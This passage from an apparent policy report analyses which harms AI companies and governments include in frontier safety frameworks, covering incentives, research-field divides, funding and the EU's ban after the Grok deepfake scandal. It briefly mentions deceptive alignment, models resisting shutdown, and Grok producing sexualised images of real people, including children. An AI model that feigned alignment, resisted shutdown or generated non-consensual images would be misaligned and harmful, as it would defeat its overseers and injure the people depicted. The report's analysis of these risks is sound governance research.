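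In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI presented the whole revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune (2025) reported that several specialists praised the clearer categories and the attention to new threats such as self-replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it may release a more dangerous model if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

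Google DeepMind's list changed more gradually. The May 2024 version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The February 2025 version added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The third version, in September 2025, added manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) defined the danger as a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. They said the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting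 shutdown* (2025), that Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations for manipulation.

The two companies largely agreed about the facts. OpenAI argued that many problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind also thought that society could defend itself against manipulation, and that the harm would develop relatively slowly. It used these points to argue against expensive security for manipulative models, but kept manipulation on the list. A company can therefore believe that society can handle a danger and still include it in its framework.

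Law may have influenced Google DeepMind's decision to add manipulation, since the final EU Code had made it a required risk two months earlier, in July 2025. The timing could also be a coincidence, because Flynn and colleagues do not mention the Code and the company was researching manipulation before it added the threshold. Law explains much better why OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

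OpenAI keeps its own Preparedness Framework separate from the framework it wrote for regulators, so we can compare the two to estimate what the law added. Two of the differences are in how they treat manipulation and how they define severe harm. The Preparedness Framework's definition starts at thousands of deaths, while the regulatory framework uses the much lower thresholds in California's SB 53. Some of the differences could be because OpenAI changed its mind, since the regulatory framework came out 13 months later. However, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework at the time as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

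Google DeepMind has no separate legal document to compare with its Frontier Safety Framework. In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI tentatively welcomes this because they think separate frameworks are unnecessary. But separate documents help readers see which risks a company would list voluntarily.

### Why a company might leave a harm out

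The incentive argument starts from the fact that a company that lists a harm pays for the tests, the safeguards and any delay to a release, while many of the benefits go to other people. Suppose a company could spend $10 million a year to prevent $100 million of expected harm. Society would gain $90 million. But if the company would have suffered only 5% of the harm, it would be spending $10 million to save itself $5 million. If it cared only about money, it would list the harm only if

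s × H > C + L

Here H is the harm that listing would prevent, s is the share of that harm the company would otherwise bear, C is the cost of tests and safeguards, and L is the additional legal risk from making a commitment.

The share s probably varies widely between harms. If terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, the model's developer could expect lawsuits, new regulation and a collapse in public trust, so s would be fairly high. A developer loses almost nothing when illustrators lose commissions or when a power station near people's homes pollutes more. For concentrated power, s could even be negative, because the developer might be among those who gain power. One expert in the Delphi study wrote of power centralization that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

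The legal risk L depends on how lawmakers write the rules. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A law that only punishes companies for breaking their own promises encourages them to promise less. California and the EU partly avoid this problem by requiring companies to cover certain risks. For other risks, vague wording or silence is safer, although silence also has legal dangers. A court might blame a company for ignoring a harm it should have foreseen, and a documented effort to prevent the harm could help in its defence.

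Competition makes this worse. Even if every developer were willing to pay to test for a harm, none may want to be the only one paying. The MIT AI Risk Initiative makes this argument about safety in general and concludes that AI needs enforceable rules. Some frameworks already let a company take its competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards fall across the industry. The Delphi experts ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks, but neither company lists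 competition as a danger.

The Delphi study supports one premise of the incentive argument. Its experts considered developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and users and the public most vulnerable to them. They judged responsibility by an actor's duty to act, its skills and resources, and how far it causes the harm. They judged vulnerability by how much an actor depends on or is exposed to AI, and how much it would suffer if things went wrong. Few panel members worked at frontier AI companies, so this view of who should act comes mostly from outside those companies.

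This mismatch does not explain which harms companies leave out, because the public is also more vulnerable than developers to biological weapons, which companies list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative itself points out that the same mismatch exists in aviation and medicine, where regulators and liability law make manufacturers attend to dangers that fall on other people. To explain a particular omission, the mismatch would have to be larger for that harm than for the harms companies list, or companies would have to face weaker legal pressure over it. That prediction follows from the argument about s, but nobody has estimated s for each of the 24 risks.

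Some evidence fits the prediction. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in cyber evaluations. xAI published its final framework in August without them. The company seems to have removed a rule that had become inconvenient, although it may have had technical reasons. More generally, Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat.

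OpenAI's response to cyberattack risk is harder to explain by self-interest alone. When it concluded in August 2026 that Astra might reach its highest threshold, the company paused training for about two weeks. It also required new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing power, for its most capable training runs. A company that listed only harms it could address with little disruption would not have put itself in this position. However, a model that can break into almost anything can also break into its developer's own systems, a danger OpenAI mentions in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would therefore bear a fairly large share of the harm from cyberattacks.

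It may also matter that OpenAI wrote the rule before it knew how expensive it would be to follow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that eight of the 12 companies have included conditions for halting development. When a company adds a harm to its list years before any model could cause it, the expense may seem remote. The incentive to weaken the rule grows as models approach the threshold, so what OpenAI does with its cyber threshold in the rewritten framework will be better evidence of its motives than the original list.

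### What company researchers study

Companies also influence frameworks indirectly, through the research they publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. They compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which take place before a model's release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, and the use of AI in health care and finance.

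The frameworks follow a similar pattern, mostly covering what a model can do before its public release. If companies develop tests mainly for dangers before release, those dangers will be easier to write into a framework later. Outside researchers can't easily study dangers that appear after release, because companies control the data on how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving researchers more access to these data.

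A count of papers can miss work that companies keep private. Staff who remove scam accounts or investigate influence operations may know a great deal about misuse but rarely publish papers on it. Publishing the details could help the people they are trying to stop. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney and colleagues tried to account for unpublished work. They sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach, then asked how much reason a company has to pursue each approach, whether or not it publishes the results.

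Multi-agent safety was one of the approaches with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives. A company has good commercial reasons to make its own agent reliable, but less reason to study what happens when its agents interact with those of several other companies, because no company causes the resulting problems or can fix them alone. This could help explain why so few frameworks mention multi-agent risks. But Delaney and colleagues relied on their own judgment of the incentives rather than observing them, so their study shows that the explanation is plausible but does not test it.

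### How governments change the lists

Elected governments, like AI companies, have reasons to give some harms priority over others. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The explicit exclusion of bias was a more definite change than the emphasis on security, which was partly a change of label. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, and the dangers at the top of the new list had been priorities before.

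In the United States, the changes began before the AI Action Plan. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. The instructions no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and they made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following month, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

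The White House's instruction to NIST may change less than it seems to. Much of the framework's material on diversity, equity and inclusion concerns the workforce that manages AI risks, not the people AI might harm. The framework covers unfair treatment by AI systems separately, as harmful bias, which the instruction doesn't mention. The instruction also doesn't mention NIST's profile for generative AI, which lists both "information integrity" and environmental impacts among its risks. NIST could therefore delete every reference the White House objected to and still tell organisations to check for discrimination, or it could take the instruction as a signal to remove much more. It is still revising the text.

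Severity does not explain the choice of subjects. The Delphi experts, who answered later in 2025, ranked false information among the five most severe risks and estimated a 17% chance that environmental harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The White House presented its instruction as a way to protect free speech. Supporters would argue that official efforts against misinformation can encourage companies to suppress lawful opinions. That is a reason to be careful about remedies, but a weaker reason to stop organisations from considering whether their own systems produce falsehoods, and it does not apply to climate change.

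Bias became a lower priority in three places within about six months. The British government excluded it in February 2025, the draft EU Code made it optional in March, and the White House ordered changes in July. There is no sign that AI had become less discriminatory over that period. The three bodies had different aims, and the EU drafters partly reversed their decision, so the changes should not be described as one campaign. But the timing suggests that a change in political mood can affect several risk lists at once, even when they are written independently.

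Government lists of harms can also influence company lists. OpenAI writes that its Frontier Governance Framework draws on NIST's framework, among other standards. Companies can still consider a harm after it is removed from a voluntary standard, but a compliance officer who works from the new text may never come across it. The effect should be smallest for risks that the law requires companies to address, which is why manipulation can stay on OpenAI's list even if NIST deletes it.

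### Self-interest, other departments or the worst outcomes

Companies might defend their short lists by arguing that staff can't watch closely for every risk, so a framework for extreme dangers should cover only a few and leave the rest to other departments. Google DeepMind writes that its framework complements wider responsibility and safety practices, which address other risks. OpenAI says that its safety work covers many harms below the threshold for the Preparedness Framework.

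If companies sincerely focused on the worst outcomes, their lists should follow severity. The lists do this for weapons and cyberattacks, which are near the top of the Delphi ranking, but not for concentrated power. A company could reasonably reply that concentrated power is not something a model does, so a threshold for model capabilities is the wrong tool. But Google DeepMind already has thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, partly because such AI could reduce society's ability to manage risks. A company could similarly set a threshold for models that would let a small group run a government or an army without anyone else's cooperation. Companies sincerely looking for the worst outcomes should also look for unfamiliar ones, but all 12 companies scored close to zero on this.

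If other departments deal with the omitted harms, there should be evidence of their work. There is some for persuasion, since OpenAI named the rules, investigations and legislation that would cover it. The evidence for other harms is thinner. OpenAI (2026) has a public policy agenda with sections on young people's safety, deepfakes, energy, and workers whose jobs change, and the first of its stated principles is democratization. The company is clearly willing to discuss these subjects, but a policy agenda mostly concerns what governments and society should do, and it does not commit the company to delay a release. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on environmental impact has become much less detailed since 2022, which we would not expect if another department had taken over the job.

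Reorganisations make it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for which AI risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If outsiders cannot establish who assesses the risks a framework lists, they are unlikely to find out who is responsible for those it omits.

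If companies acted out of self-interest, they would leave out the harms that cost them the most to address and hurt them the least. Environmental harm and concentrated power fit this pattern, but manipulation fits it less well. Google earns most of its money from advertising and could expect awkward questions about a model that changes people's beliefs, yet it added manipulation. OpenAI, which had a much smaller stake in advertising in 2025, had dropped persuasion five months earlier. These two decisions are limited evidence, particularly since the EU Code may have influenced Google, but they are a reason not to assume that a company's business model determines which harms it lists.

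Cases in which only one possible cause changes would provide better evidence. For example, a new law that made developers pay for their data centres' pollution would raise the companies' share of the cost without changing how severe the pollution is. If environmental harm then appeared in their frameworks, self-interest would be the likely reason it had been missing. To test the idea of a division of labour, researchers could follow a harm after a company removes it from a framework and check whether the staff, tests and public reporting devoted to it move to another department or stop.

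Internal records would be the best evidence of why OpenAI left out concentrated power. The fuller framework that OpenAI summarises for the public should explain how the company identified its systemic risks, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it. If it contains a serious assessment of concentrated power and a reasoned decision to leave it out, the company will have a good answer to the charge of self-interest. If nobody raised the subject, the omission would look more like what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision. If someone proposed including it and lawyers removed it because of the liability, that would be direct evidence for the incentive argument, which currently has none.

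## Studies of who writes the frameworks

Research on AI harms developed in two communities, AI safety and AI ethics, which mostly study different harms. If framework authors list the harms their own field studies, cite their colleagues and start from earlier lists, a harm that neither field studies could stay off the lists however serious it is. There is good evidence that authors keep the harms on their earlier lists. It is much less clear that the split between the fields determines which harms authors list, because frameworks that include a central concern of AI safety are nearly as likely as the rest to include a central concern of AI ethics.

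### Two fields and the harms they study

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the fields of AI safety and AI ethics both took shape from the mid-2010s. AI safety began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. AI ethics came out of older research on the social effects of algorithms, and grew when systems in everyday use began to cause visible harm.

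*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. It found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers at 6.0%. Harm to people or social groups came up in 78% of the ethics abstracts and 11% of the safety abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

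Part of this division comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the models to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated the bias mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge this, so they checked the wording of the abstracts separately. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe the harm.

Their counts allow a rough test of whether framework authors list the subjects that researchers study. The table compares the number of papers mainly about each subject with the share of the AI Risk Repository's frameworks that mention the nearest subdomain.

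| Subject of the papers | Papers | Nearest subdomain | Frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | Unfair discrimination | 63% |
| Privacy | 949 | Loss of privacy | 56% |
| Labour and data work | 58 | Inequality and worse jobs | 44% |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 | Environmental harm | 38% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | Multi-agent risks | 7% |
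| Dangerous-capability tests and biorisk | 12 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| AI welfare | 1 | AI welfare and rights | 3% |

The two most studied subjects are also among those that frameworks list most often, and AI welfare is last on both measures. But frameworks mention environmental harm and weapons far more often than the amount of research would suggest. A framework can list a harm on the basis of one paper, or none. The low figure for weapons research is also misleading, since some of the 422 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) may deal with weapons, and a lot of safety research never appears at a conference. Concentrated power can't be tested this way because neither field's set of subjects had a category for it.

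*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences. It partly avoided the problem with conferences by including preprints from safety laboratories. Unequal environmental damage, algorithmic management of workers and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision appeared mostly in the ethics papers, while self-improving AI and collusion between AI agents appeared mostly in the safety papers. Both fields worked on misuse, opaque models and weak governance.

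A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Both scores were below 3 in 95.4% of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal. That seems too strong for most of the papers, since someone who proves a theorem about private data has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, and 59 seriously tried to bring the fields together.

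### What a co-authorship network measures

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a co-authorship network to study who works with whom. Each author in the network is a point, and a line (a "tie") joins two authors who have written a paper together.

They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard false matches. That left 6,442 papers. Each paper got a score, the number of safety keywords divided by the number of all matching keywords, so a pure safety paper scores 1 and a pure ethics paper 0. Authors got scores from their papers in the same way. Roytburg and Miller then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, and calculated

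within-group share = (safety–safety ties + ethics–ethics ties) / all ties

The result was 83.1%. With two groups of about these sizes, random collaboration would give a share of roughly one half.

The 83.1% figure seems either to leave out the authors who belonged to neither pure group or to assign them to one side. These mixed authors made up 51% of the total (2,328 of 4,564) and are the people most likely to connect the fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were within their own group. These two percentages produce exactly 83.1% overall if every tie is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, which leaves no separate category for mixed authors.

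The labels also come from the same papers as the ties. If two people's only papers are two they wrote together about safety, they automatically get the same label and their tie counts as within-group. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they shuffled the labels at random, and the share of within-group ties was significantly higher in the real network. But shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels and the papers, so the comparison can't correct for this.

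Other measures suggest a milder separation. Chains of co-authors linked 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The shortest paths between the fields are concentrated among a few well-connected authors, but this is mostly a feature of the network as a whole rather than of the divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of these paths, which makes the connection look fragile, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels.

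A high within-group share means that a typical safety researcher has few co-authors in ethics, but the two groups may still read each other's work and agree about which harms are severe. Heart surgeons and dermatologists also seldom write papers together, though both consider skin cancer serious. The relevant question is whether the people who write frameworks leave out the other field's harms.

### How far the split reaches the lists

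Researchers at different institutions sometimes list different harms, as two widely cited lists from 2023 show. Slattery and colleagues coded both lists using the same 24 subdomains of AI risk. The overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, covers six subdomains, including weapons and AI pursuing its own goals, but leaves out discrimination, privacy and environmental harm. The list by Shelby and colleagues, whose lead author works at Google Research, covers ten, including those three, but leaves out weapons and AI pursuing its own goals. The lists share only two subdomains, one covering disinformation and surveillance and the other concentrated power.

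Both teams list concentrated power, which is striking because so few federal documents mention it. The subdomain is so broad that the two teams may mean different things by it. But its presence on both lists makes it hard to argue that legislators neglect the subject because only one research community has heard of it.

The split nearly disappears across the whole Repository. Unfair discrimination appears in 21 of the 35 frameworks that list AI pursuing its own goals (60%) and in 24 of the 37 that don't (65%). For environmental harm, the shares are 34% and 41%. With so few frameworks, differences this small could easily be chance. The split probably shrinks partly because many authors were reviewing other people's work and collected harms from both fields. The Repository's rule against single-harm documents also removed some of the most one-sided lists.

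Frontier safety frameworks follow the safety side much more closely. Silva and Oduro point out that most have no threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

Personal connections may explain some of this. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of experts with a recognised claim to advise on policy. It traces how the community's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP's summary of the research adds that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) gives conditions under which such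 communities tend to persuade, including access to decision-makers and involvement at an early or technical stage. Someone helping a company draft its first danger thresholds meets both of these conditions.

Close networks also have drawbacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and may come to think too much alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building its own institutions outside universities, the field escaped some of academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

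However, the companies' commercial interests and the EU's Code of Practice would lead to nearly the same short list of harms, so we can't infer from the frameworks' content how much the community contributed. Records of who drafted the frameworks would be more useful.

### Where the most-cited lists come from

Slattery and colleagues rank the 20 most-cited documents in the Repository by Google Scholar citations as of November 2025. The table groups them by the country of the lead author's institution.

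| Country | Lists | Citations | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 | 2,438 | DeepMind (4), Nottingham |
| China | 5 | 1,812 | Tsinghua (2), Peking, City University of Hong Kong, ByteDance |
| United States | 5 | 852 | Center for AI Safety, Google, Hugging Face, Southern California, Louisville |
| Germany | 2 | 432 | Speyer (2) |
| Australia | 2 | 363 | Sunshine Coast, Australian National University |
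| Türkiye | 1 | 226 | Karabuk |

Universities produced 12 of the 20 lists, companies produced seven, and a nonprofit produced one. Google and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, account for five lists and 37% of the citations. None of the lists comes from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The search covered only English documents, but that can't fully explain their absence, because many researchers in Nigeria and India publish in English.

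Citations are a crude measure of influence on later lists. Older documents have had longer to collect them, and people cite papers for many reasons. The second most-cited document is a general article about ChatGPT's applications and challenges, and many of the 933 works that cite it may do so for reasons unrelated to risk. Google Scholar didn't index seven reports by companies and other organisations, so they are missing from the table.

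### How harms pass from one list to the next

Four lead authors have more than one list in the Repository: Laura Weidinger at DeepMind, Bernd Wirtz at Speyer, Dan Hendrycks, and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report. Comparing each author's lists shows how much the lists changed between versions. The numbers are subdomains.

| Lead author | Earlier list | Later list | Kept | Dropped | Added |
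|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger, 2021 to 2022 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Weidinger, 2022 to 2023 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Wirtz, 2020 to 2022 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Hendrycks, 2022 to 2023 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bengio, 2024 to 2025 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Altogether, the authors kept 46 of 50 subdomains. The average framework in the Repository covers only about a third of the 24 subdomains, so unrelated lists would overlap much less, even though a few harms are popular. This fits inertia, but an author may also keep a harm because they still think it matters, and Hendrycks changed half of his list in a year. Authors also added harms much more often than they dropped them, so a harm missing from one list can still get onto a later one.

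One category shows how wording passes between teams. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues listed the risk that "anthropomorphizing systems can lead to overreliance and unsafe use". They had chatbots in mind, and they classed the risk as anticipated, meaning they expected it but had not yet observed it. The Repository team changed the category to "Overreliance on AI, unsafe use, and loss of social connection" in its first revision of this taxonomy, and to "Overreliance and unsafe use" in the next. The team also widened it to cover AI in general and to include emotional dependence and the exploitation of people's trust, which Weidinger and colleagues had listed separately.

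The Delphi experts then rated this category, and researchers used a language model to search for it in 684 federal documents. A phrase written for chatbots therefore affected both the ratings and the search results. If the Repository's team had kept loss of social connection as a separate category, we might now have a severity rating for it.

Concern about overreliance is older than the phrase. Slattery and colleagues found it in a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz and in Wirtz's 2020 article on public administration, both published before Weidinger's first list. Of the 24 frameworks that mention overreliance, 19 came after that list and have other lead authors. Some of those authors probably copied the idea and others probably noticed the problem themselves, but a table of ticks doesn't show which. Researchers would have to check which earlier list each author cites and whether the wording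 matches. Overreliance was also the only subdomain that Bengio's report dropped in 2025.

### An American and a Chinese list

Comparing lists by government bodies in different countries is another way to see how much authorship matters. The Repository includes TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* from China and NIST's profile for generative AI, both from 2024. Slattery and colleagues code them as follows.

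| Listed by | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Both | Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, false information, disinformation and surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks, lack of transparency |
| China only | Security vulnerabilities, loss of consensus reality, fraud, loss of human agency, inequality and worse jobs, competitive dynamics, AI pursuing its own goals, lack of robustness |
| United States only | Overreliance, devaluation of human effort, environmental harm |
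| Neither | Unequal performance across groups, power centralization, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, AI welfare, multi-agent risks |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. For example, NIST covers attacks on AI systems, but the coders classified them under cyberattacks. NIST's document also deals only with generative AI, so it has less reason to discuss risks such as robots failing in unfamiliar conditions. China has since issued version 2.0 of its framework, so the comparison applies only to 2024.

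Even so, the Chinese framework lists AI pursuing its own goals and the American profile does not, so the table doesn't support a simple split between Western authors worried about runaway AI and Chinese authors worried about social order. Only the American profile lists environmental harm.

Neither government body listed concentrated power. We would expect this if governments avoid subjects that might raise questions about their own power or that of companies they depend on. But the Repository also contains a 2023 report from the UK's Government Office for Science that does list it.

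### Charitable and industry funding

Funders affect which harms get listed mainly by deciding who can afford to study a harm for years. Charities inspired by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, have paid for much of AI safety's growth. Silva and Oduro argue that this money, together with political influence, moved governments' attention away from discrimination and towards hypothetical catastrophes. Roytburg and Miller call the general complaint the "distraction argument", which holds that money and talent spent on unlikely disasters are unavailable for harms people already suffer. They also describe a complaint in the other direction, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

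In the funders' defence, charities can pay for research that companies have little commercial reason to fund, such as the Repository. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and a major funder of AI safety, paid for it, and Slattery and colleagues say that the funder had no role in the design, analysis or reporting. The Repository has separate categories for discrimination, jobs and the environment, and it documents how rarely some frameworks mention them. A funder that wanted to hide these harms would probably not have paid for this work. It might still influence the field in subtler ways, for instance by making one kind of career easier than another.

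*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers receive more citations and are more insular in what they cite, and raises the possibility that companies control which subjects get studied. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article that called for more evidence before strict regulation, because five of its 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose.

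Research on social media suggests how common undisclosed industry ties can be. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that one in five papers declared a tie to industry, but about half had one. Only one in five were likely to be independent of industry once reviewers' and editors' ties were also counted. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that people rarely consider such ties when weighing evidence. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI risk frameworks.

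The most-cited lists give mixed evidence about how employers affect authors' choices. Four of the five from Google and DeepMind include environmental harm, and all three of Weidinger's also include inequality and discrimination. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes none of these. The company's researchers were evidently free to name these harms in papers, even though the company leaves them out of a document that has consequences for its own products. This fits the incentive argument better than the idea that industry authors avoid awkward subjects altogether.

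### People who were already worried

The main weakness of all this evidence is that people choose their field. Suppose a fifth of computer science students already think loss of control is the worst danger from AI, and they all go into AI safety. They will put loss of control first in their lists of risks. An observer might conclude that the field taught them to worry about it, although it changed nobody's mind. Similarly, students who have seen a relative wrongly refused a loan may go into AI ethics.

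Geoffrey Hinton spent his career developing neural networks, outside the AI safety community. Silva and Oduro quote him telling Rolling Stone that digital intelligence surpassing humans is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. They treat the remark as typical of the safety movement, but the view it expresses could equally be the reason he now sides with that movement.

The same problem affects studies of funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* notes that scientists may become prominent because of their industry ties, or may gain those ties because they are already prominent. Similarly, a charity that funds people who worry about pandemics will have grantees who worry about pandemics, whether or not its money influences their views.

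How specialists came to worry about a harm matters a great deal for whether we should trust the lists. Their concern is a better guide to the danger if they joined the field because they had looked at the evidence than if they absorbed the concern from colleagues. This matters less for predicting which harms the lists cover. A standards body that invites ten safety researchers and no ethicists will probably produce a list of safety researchers' concerns, however they came to hold them.

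Surveys that follow people over time could separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask students to rate the 24 subdomains before they choose a specialty and again three years later. If safety and ethics students already differed at the start and moved no further apart, selection would be the better explanation. A funder with more good applicants than money could also award some fellowships by lottery and compare the later ratings of winners and losers, who would have been equally worried, on average, when they applied.

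## Case studies of incidents and experiments on public attention

Risk lists already covered AI-made sexual images, emotional dependence on chatbots and loss of control over AI before the incidents that made these harms famous. The incidents affected laws more than risk lists. The scandal over sexual images led to a ban within a year, and the first law on companion chatbots took effect about 20 months after a teenager's death. Inequality and environmental harm have had no comparable incident. Experiments suggest that alarm about one AI risk doesn't make the public worry less about others. But legislatures and agencies have limited time and money, so focusing on one risk may lead them to neglect others.

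### Sexual images made with Grok

For about eleven days from 29 December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 41% sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

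Risk researchers already knew about this harm. A third of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository mention "exposure to toxic content", a category whose examples include child sexual abuse material and pornography. One expert in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which finished a month before the scandal, described realistic pornographic content based on images of real people as a harm already happening.

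But the EU's AI Act did not prohibit systems that make such images. The European Commission was supposed to review the Act's list of prohibited practices every year and missed the first deadline in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 did not include a ban either, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took about eleven months from the start of the scandal.

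| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments to the AI Act, without a ban |
| 29 December 2025 to 9 January 2026 | Grok makes about 3 million sexualised images |
| 14 January 2026 | X restricts the feature |
| 15 January | 57 members of the European Parliament call for a ban |
| March | The Council and the Parliament each add a ban to their negotiating positions |
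| 7 May | The two institutions agree on a text |
| 8 July | The EU adopts the amendments |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from selling AI systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them this way and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The ban on non-consensual images applies only to realistic depictions of someone's intimate parts or of sexual acts. It generally doesn't cover an image that puts a real woman in a bikini against her wishes, although Grok's bikini images were part of the scandal.

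Visible victims help explain why EU legislators banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal". The EU gave a broader reason, the widespread use of such systems since it passed the AI Act in 2024. Legislators also had a remedy available, because EU criminal law already defined child sexual abuse material. The new text, which Jarovsky quotes, refers to that definition.

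Political timing best explains the speed. When the scandal broke, the EU was already negotiating amendments to the AI Act for other reasons, so supporters of a ban could add it to a bill that was likely to pass. Without that bill, they would probably have had to wait for the Commission's overdue review. But an open bill was not enough by itself, since the Commission had drafted it without a ban. (The Parliament might have added one even without Grok, because members often propose new subjects during negotiations.)

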